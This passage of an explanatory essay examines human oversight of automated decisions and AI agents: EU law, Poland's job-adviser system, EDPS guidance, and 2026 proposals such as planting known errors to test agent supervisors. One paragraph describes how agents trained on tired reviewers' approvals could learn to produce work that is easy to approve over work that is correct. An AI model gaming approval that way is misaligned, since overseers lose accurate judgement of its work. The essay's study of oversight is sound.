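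As some laws are worded, adding a human reviewer can make an automated system lawful even if the reviewer never changes a decision. The EU's data protection law restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", and Washington State allows some uses of facial recognition if a person reviews high-impact decisions. In Poland, job advisers were formally free to override a system that sorted unemployed people into categories of support from 2014 to 2019. The European Data Protection Supervisor reports that the advisers had heavy workloads and little guidance, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

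The harm formula supports part of Green's argument. A supervisor who catches only 30% of failures still does some good, but a modest relaxation of standards would cancel that benefit. No study described here measures how much agencies relax their standards because a person is involved.

Defenders of oversight reply that catching errors as they happen is only one of its purposes. It can also ensure that someone must answer for a decision (accountability) and that the person affected can challenge it (contestability). A welfare claimant knows their own income and may spot a mistake that no reviewer could see in the file. An official with the time and power to correct it doesn't need to watch the system constantly. The EDPS includes a right to challenge decisions in court among the principles it takes from the legal scholar Johann Laux. This reply is convincing for decisions that can be reversed,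 but an appeal can't undo a car crash. It also fails if the official merely takes the blame, as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

Green would also keep human oversight, but he wants agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and obtain public approval before using the algorithm. This would make agencies answerable before anything goes wrong. A drawback is that it would delay algorithms that improve on existing decisions. Green cites evidence that algorithms can be more accurate, fair and consistent than public servants.

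The EDPS advises organisations to allow enough time for each review, protect staff who override the system, include examples of its failures in training, and arrange regular external audits. Where time permits, reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the system's output.

Such measures may not be enough if the organisation's goals are the problem. The EDPS describes a study of 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending by the European Commission's research centre. The professionals were no more likely to follow an AI system designed to be fair than one that wasn't, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

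### Proposals for people who supervise AI agents

In August 2026, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* adapted many of these ideas to people who supervise AI agents. It proposes planting known errors in an agent's work and giving supervisors who miss them a break, a different task or retraining. Agents would group related actions for review instead of interrupting at every step. Employers would enforce breaks, have staff regularly do the work without AI, and avoid appointing overseers who benefit when the agent's work is approved.

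Employers could also track how supervisors review an agent's work. If the agent's tasks become more complex but the supervisor doesn't spend more time checking them, the supervisor may be paying less attention. The paper acknowledges that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the data to judge performance. Staff who know their review time counts may also leave the window open for longer. Planted errors are harder to game because the supervisor has to find them.

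The paper also describes how poor supervision could make agents worse. If developers train agents on people's approvals, and tired people approve whatever sounds confident, training could favour work that is easy to approve over work that is correct. Developers would need to have the quality of the approvals checked independently before training on them.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. According to the paper, the two differ because a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person must authorise while it works. Another objection is that better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary, but according to the paper, nobody has demonstrated such agents and current safety rules still depend on people. These are reasons to try the proposals, but the paper includes no test of whether the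 proposals would help people catch more of an agent's mistakes.

A supervisor may also lack the power to stop every agent involved in a task. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, point out that a company can govern all the agents in its own internal system, but not the agents of other organisations that they deal with. Its staff can shut down their own purchasing agent, for example, but not the supplier's agent that is still acting on the order. The company would need to agree in advance with the supplier on who can halt a transaction and how to reverse it.
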